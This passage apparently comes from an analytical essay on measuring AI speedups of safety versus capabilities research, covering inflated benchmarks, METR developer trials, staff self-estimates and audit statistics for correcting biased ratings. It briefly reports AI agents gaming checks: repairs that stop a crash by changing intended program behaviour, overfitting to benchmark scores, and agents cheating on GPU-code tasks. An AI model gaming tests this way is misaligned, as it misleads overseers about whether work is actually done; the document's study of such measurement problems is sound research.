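However, some safety research, such as theoretical work, could speed up more than other research because it needs little computing power. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from Greenblatt in which overall progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and computing power to the power of 0.45. Under this formula, doubling labour raises progress by only 46% if computing power stays the same. Doubling labour could come closer to doubling progress in research that needs little computing power. The parts that people can turn into theorems may speed up especially quickly, because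 a proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof.

Gains will probably also vary a lot within safety research. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a post about using AI agents for a fairly conceptual project, argues that the speedup depends mostly on how conceptual or empirical the work is, and predicts larger gains for most other safety research. If that is right, conceptual research will speed up least. It is also the hardest to check, so its ratings may be the most inflated. Inflated ratings could therefore hide the slow progress of conceptual research from the people who need to know about it.

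### Capability benchmarks are inflated too

The comparison assumed that the capabilities score was accurate, which is too generous. Benchmarks can also accept work that doesn't hold up.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, to review 296 AI-written fixes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade fixes for real software problems. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. The noise was considerable, as they accepted only 68% of a set of human fixes that the projects had already merged.

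If the human fixes are a fair comparison, counting fixes that pass the tests would give a distortion factor of about 2. But the human fixes had already passed a review, usually after feedback, while the AI had one attempt. Some of the rejections were about code style, which doesn't make a fix wrong. The newest models in the study were also from 2025. METR claims only that the benchmark overstated how useful the models' first attempts were, not that the models couldn't write acceptable fixes.

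*PatchBench* (2026) finds a similar problem with repairs to security flaws. On average, 83.1% of the AI agents' repairs stopped the crash that had revealed the flaw, but agents properly solved only 45.3% of the tasks. Many repairs stopped the crash by changing what the program was supposed to do. Checking only whether the crash stopped therefore overstated success by a factor of 1.83 and ranked the agents incorrectly. The comparison has no human group, so 1.83 is a distortion factor for speedup only if human repairs never fail in this way.

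Bad tests can also make AI look worse. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some of the tests accept incomplete solutions, but others reject correct ones because they require details missing from the task description.

Inflation may also grow when AI systems improve their own work by trial and error against a benchmark. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes people who run such loops at scale and see overfitting to the score as the main weakness. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), however, agents produced by selection on a numerical grade showed no sign of exploiting it. On separate tasks that required fast code for graphics processors, later versions of the agents cheated less than earlier ones.

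In the invented comparison, capabilities research truly gains more than safety research only if its measured speedup of 2.0 is inflated by a factor of less than 1.33, because 2.0/1.33 is 1.5, the true speedup of safety research. If the factor were as high as 1.83, the true speedup of capabilities research would be about 1.1. Safety research would then be gaining more, and the company's conclusion would be correct even though both measured speedups were wrong.

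A fair comparison requires checking the scores in both capabilities and safety research. Capabilities research probably has less lasting inflation, because a training method that only looks good on a benchmark tends to disappoint when a company trains its next model with it. Some safety research also has benchmarks, such as the tests Anthropic used to score its automated researchers, and these need checking like any other benchmark.

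### What people believe about their own speed

Many estimates of AI's benefit come from companies asking their staff how much faster it makes them, rather than from reviewers. These self-estimates can also be badly wrong.

The clearest evidence is a randomised trial at METR, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), which followed 16 programmers through 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The programmers described each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

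The programmers believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast (1/0.80), but it had made them 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19). The distortion factor is about 1.49, a little higher than the one from the executed ideas. The programmers misjudged time and the reviewers misjudged quality, so an estimate that depends on both kinds of judgement could contain both errors.

Outside experts did no better. Economists predicted that AI would shorten the tasks by 39%, and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

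The tools are far better now, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's research. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, it estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten programmers who had returned from the first trial and by 4% for the new ones (METR, 2026). Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning programmers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones.

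METR thinks these estimates are probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

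*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a blog post by the pseudonymous TFD (2026), looked for signs of this in the data. The speedup was 6% over the whole sample but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This difference supports METR's explanation, because the missing tasks were mostly ones with high expected gains, but it can't show how large the speedup was on tasks that nobody submitted.

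In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent said that AI made them 3 times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median multiplier was between 1.4 and 2, depending on the question's wording.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or it may have led them to overcorrect. Seven respondents said on at least two questions that AI had made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could look at the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the survey may also have attracted people with unusual views on AI.

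### Speed and value

The gap between 3 times the speed and at most twice the value can arise without anyone making a mistake, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. METR (2026) explains in a note on task substitution why this makes speed a poor measure of value. In its example, a programmer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing code changes, and each document or change takes an hour. AI halves the time per change, so the programmer writes four documents and eight changes a day instead of four of each.

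With AI, the original day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a speedup of 1.33. The new day's work takes eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a speedup of 1.5. The gain in value is between the two. If value is the square root of documents times changes, as METR assumes in one version, the gain is 1.41.

The range widens as AI improves. If a change used to take five hours and now takes one, the speedup is 1.67 on the old tasks and 3.0 on the new ones, while value rises by a factor of 2.24. METR calls a task that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". For example, an interpretability researcher might spend an hour building an elaborate interactive chart that would once have taken a week. Counting this as a week of research would overstate the speedup even if the chart were flawless.

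Kwa applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's report that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest version of his model gives a research speedup of √8, or about 2.8. But AI-written code can be longer than it needs to be. In METR's first trial, programmers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task with AI. Kwa adjusts for this using a middle value of 1.83, which he calls sketchy. With the added assumption that AI helps less with high-stakes code, he gets a speedup of about 1.8 to 2.1.

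His own best guess is about 2.5, partly because he doubts that wordier code explains much of the recent growth. The median answer in Anthropic's March 2026 staff survey was 4. That figure isn't necessarily inflated, because AI may also help with tasks other than coding. But the difference shows how much the result depends on what people count, even before anyone asks whether the research is right.

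Chan and colleagues recommend that companies survey their safety and capabilities teams separately, which would take little effort and fill an obvious gap. Comparing the answers would work best if both teams misjudged their speed by a similar percentage, but safety teams often lack the frequent corrections that capabilities teams get from benchmarks. A company would therefore need to check both teams' answers against outcomes.

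### Auditing a random sample

A study can correct inflated ratings without finding the truth about every paper. It can have experts rate everything, then pick a random sample of the AI-assisted work and another of the unassisted work and audit those carefully. For an idea, an audit means carrying it out. For a finished paper, it could mean rerunning the experiments and adding the missing controls, such as rewriting the texts in the invented "deception feature" paper. The auditors then score each piece on the same scale as the original reviewers. For each group,

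corrected average = average rating of all work − average of (rating − audit score) in the sample

In the earlier example of differential inflation, AI-assisted papers averaged 7, inflated by 2 points, and unassisted papers averaged 5.5, inflated by half a point. Subtracting the inflation leaves both groups at 5, and the apparent advantage of AI disappears. To estimate the speedup, researchers can then multiply each group's corrected average by its number of papers per hour and compare the results, though the estimate can still depend on where the scale starts.

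Each group needs its own correction. Subtracting the overall average error of 1.25 points from both would leave averages of 5.75 and 4.25, still 1.5 points apart. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (2026) shows that separate corrections remove the bias however poor the original ratings are. It also traces the method, known in machine learning as prediction-powered inference, to survey statistics from the 1970s.

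The number of audits depends on how much the errors vary from paper to paper. If their standard deviation is *σ* and the study audits *n* papers in each group, the standard error of the difference in inflation is

standard error = *σ* × √(2/*n*)

With a *σ* of 2 points, 32 audits per group give a standard error of 0.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about one point either way. That would probably be enough to detect differential inflation of 1.35 points, the figure from the executed ideas. Halving the standard error would take 128 audits per group, four times as many.

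Even 32 audits per group would be expensive. Si and colleagues' participants spent an average of 103 hours on each idea. At that rate, 64 audits would take about 6,600 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. With the same pay of $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus per audit, they would cost about $170,000 before reviews and computing. At the $150 an hour that Becker and colleagues paid experienced programmers, they would cost almost $1 million. Checking a finished paper should often cost less than carrying out an idea from scratch. AI agents could also do much of the work, but an agent based on the model that wrote a paper may miss the same errors.

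### Getting more from each audit

It may be better to ignore the ratings and compare the audit scores of the two groups. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) treats this comparison as the baseline that any correction has to beat. PPI++, one of the corrections it tests, typically makes the audits 1.3 to 1.5 times as efficient, so a study would need about a quarter to a third fewer audits.

Ratings help only if they predict audit scores reasonably well. In the study by Si and colleagues, overall ideation and execution scores were almost uncorrelated. Suppose ratings and audit scores are uncorrelated and each have a standard deviation of 1.5. The differences between them then have a standard deviation of about 2.1, so subtracting the average error requires 36 audits per group for a standard error of 0.5, while comparing the audit scores directly requires only 18. The simple correction would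 need fewer audits than the direct comparison only if the correlation were above 0.5.

Measuring the error in the ratings would still be useful, because other studies could use that measurement to correct ratings they lack the resources to audit. They would have to assume that their reviewers and AI tools were similar to those in the study where the error was measured.

False pass rates are harder to estimate than average ratings, because only unsound work can be used to estimate them. Suppose a larger study had the same shares of unsound work as the invented example, 70% with AI and 60% without. A random sample of 32 papers per group would then contain about 22 unsound AI-assisted papers and 19 unsound unassisted ones. At false pass rates of 45% and 20%, reviewers would have accepted about ten of the 22 and four of the 19. The difference between the two rates would be only 1.8 times its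 standard error, so the study could easily miss it. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives a more extreme example from data on job advertisements, in which a random check of 250 records would find only about 18 of the errors that matter most.

Auditing only the accepted papers is a way to estimate speedup that takes less work. In the original example with 20 and 10 papers, audits would show that 75% of the accepted papers produced without AI are sound, and 46% of those produced with it. Multiplying these shares by the 4.8 and 11.7 accepted papers gives 3.6 and 5.4 sound ones, and the correct speedup of 1.5. This works because reviewers in the example accept the same share of sound papers from both groups. A study would need to audit some rejected papers to check this.

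A study can also audit some kinds of paper more often than others, as long as it corrects for the difference. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) weights each audited case by one divided by its chance of selection. If a study audits half of the highly rated papers and a tenth of the rest, each audited paper counts as 2 papers in the highly rated group and 10 in the other. The study has to choose papers at random within each group. If researchers volunteer their papers for audit, no weighting will reliably fix the result.

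### What an audit can miss

An audit only removes inflation that the auditors can detect. Chan and colleagues propose that companies check random samples of AI-written code and analyses for defects, and record whether people found each defect during review or later. They warn that existing ways of finding errors may work better on human work than on AI work. The audits would then miss too many AI errors, and the corrected speedup would still be too high. Their proposal also covers only AI-generated work, but to estimate a speedup, companies would have to check unassisted work equally carefully, with auditors who don't know which work used AI.

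The comparison can also be biased before anyone rates the work. METR's second trial shows how hard it now is to find people who will work without AI. Some programmers in that trial were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without it, and one finished none of them. Dropping unfinished projects would make the remaining unassisted work unrepresentative. A study of safety research should therefore choose the projects before assigning them at random, and count the hours spent on every project, including those that fail. METR suggests short, intensive experiments and higher pay to keep people in the group without AI.

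For conceptual research, there may be nothing to audit the ratings against. A study could estimate the distortion factor on research that people can check and assume that it also applies to the rest, but the factor is probably larger where checking is harder. Reporting a range would be more honest. For example, if the measured speedup is 2.4, a distortion factor between 1.2 and 1.5 would put the true speedup between 1.6 and 2.0.

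### When ratings understate the speedup

The distortion factor can also be below 1. Reviewers may mark down sound work because they think AI wrote it. Suppose that in the invented example they accepted only 60% of sound AI-assisted papers, instead of 90%, and 20% of unsound papers from either source. They would accept 6.4 AI-assisted papers, and the measured speedup would be 1.33, below the true speedup of 1.5.

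AI could also reduce the share of unsound work, for instance by running controls that researchers used to skip because they took too long. Suppose the team writes 15 papers with AI and 9 are sound, compared with 4 out of 10 without it. The true speedup is 2.25. With a false pass rate of 20% for both groups, reviewers accept 9.3 papers with AI and 4.8 without it, so the measured speedup is only 1.94. It is too low because unsound papers make up a larger share of the unassisted total, which inflates that total more.

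Expert ratings could miss much of AI's benefit if it mainly helped people to abandon bad ideas sooner or to make a few very large advances. A researcher who uses AI to test an idea in a day and drops it has saved weeks, but there is no paper to rate. Rating scales also have a maximum, so a useful result and a breakthrough that both score 10 count the same.
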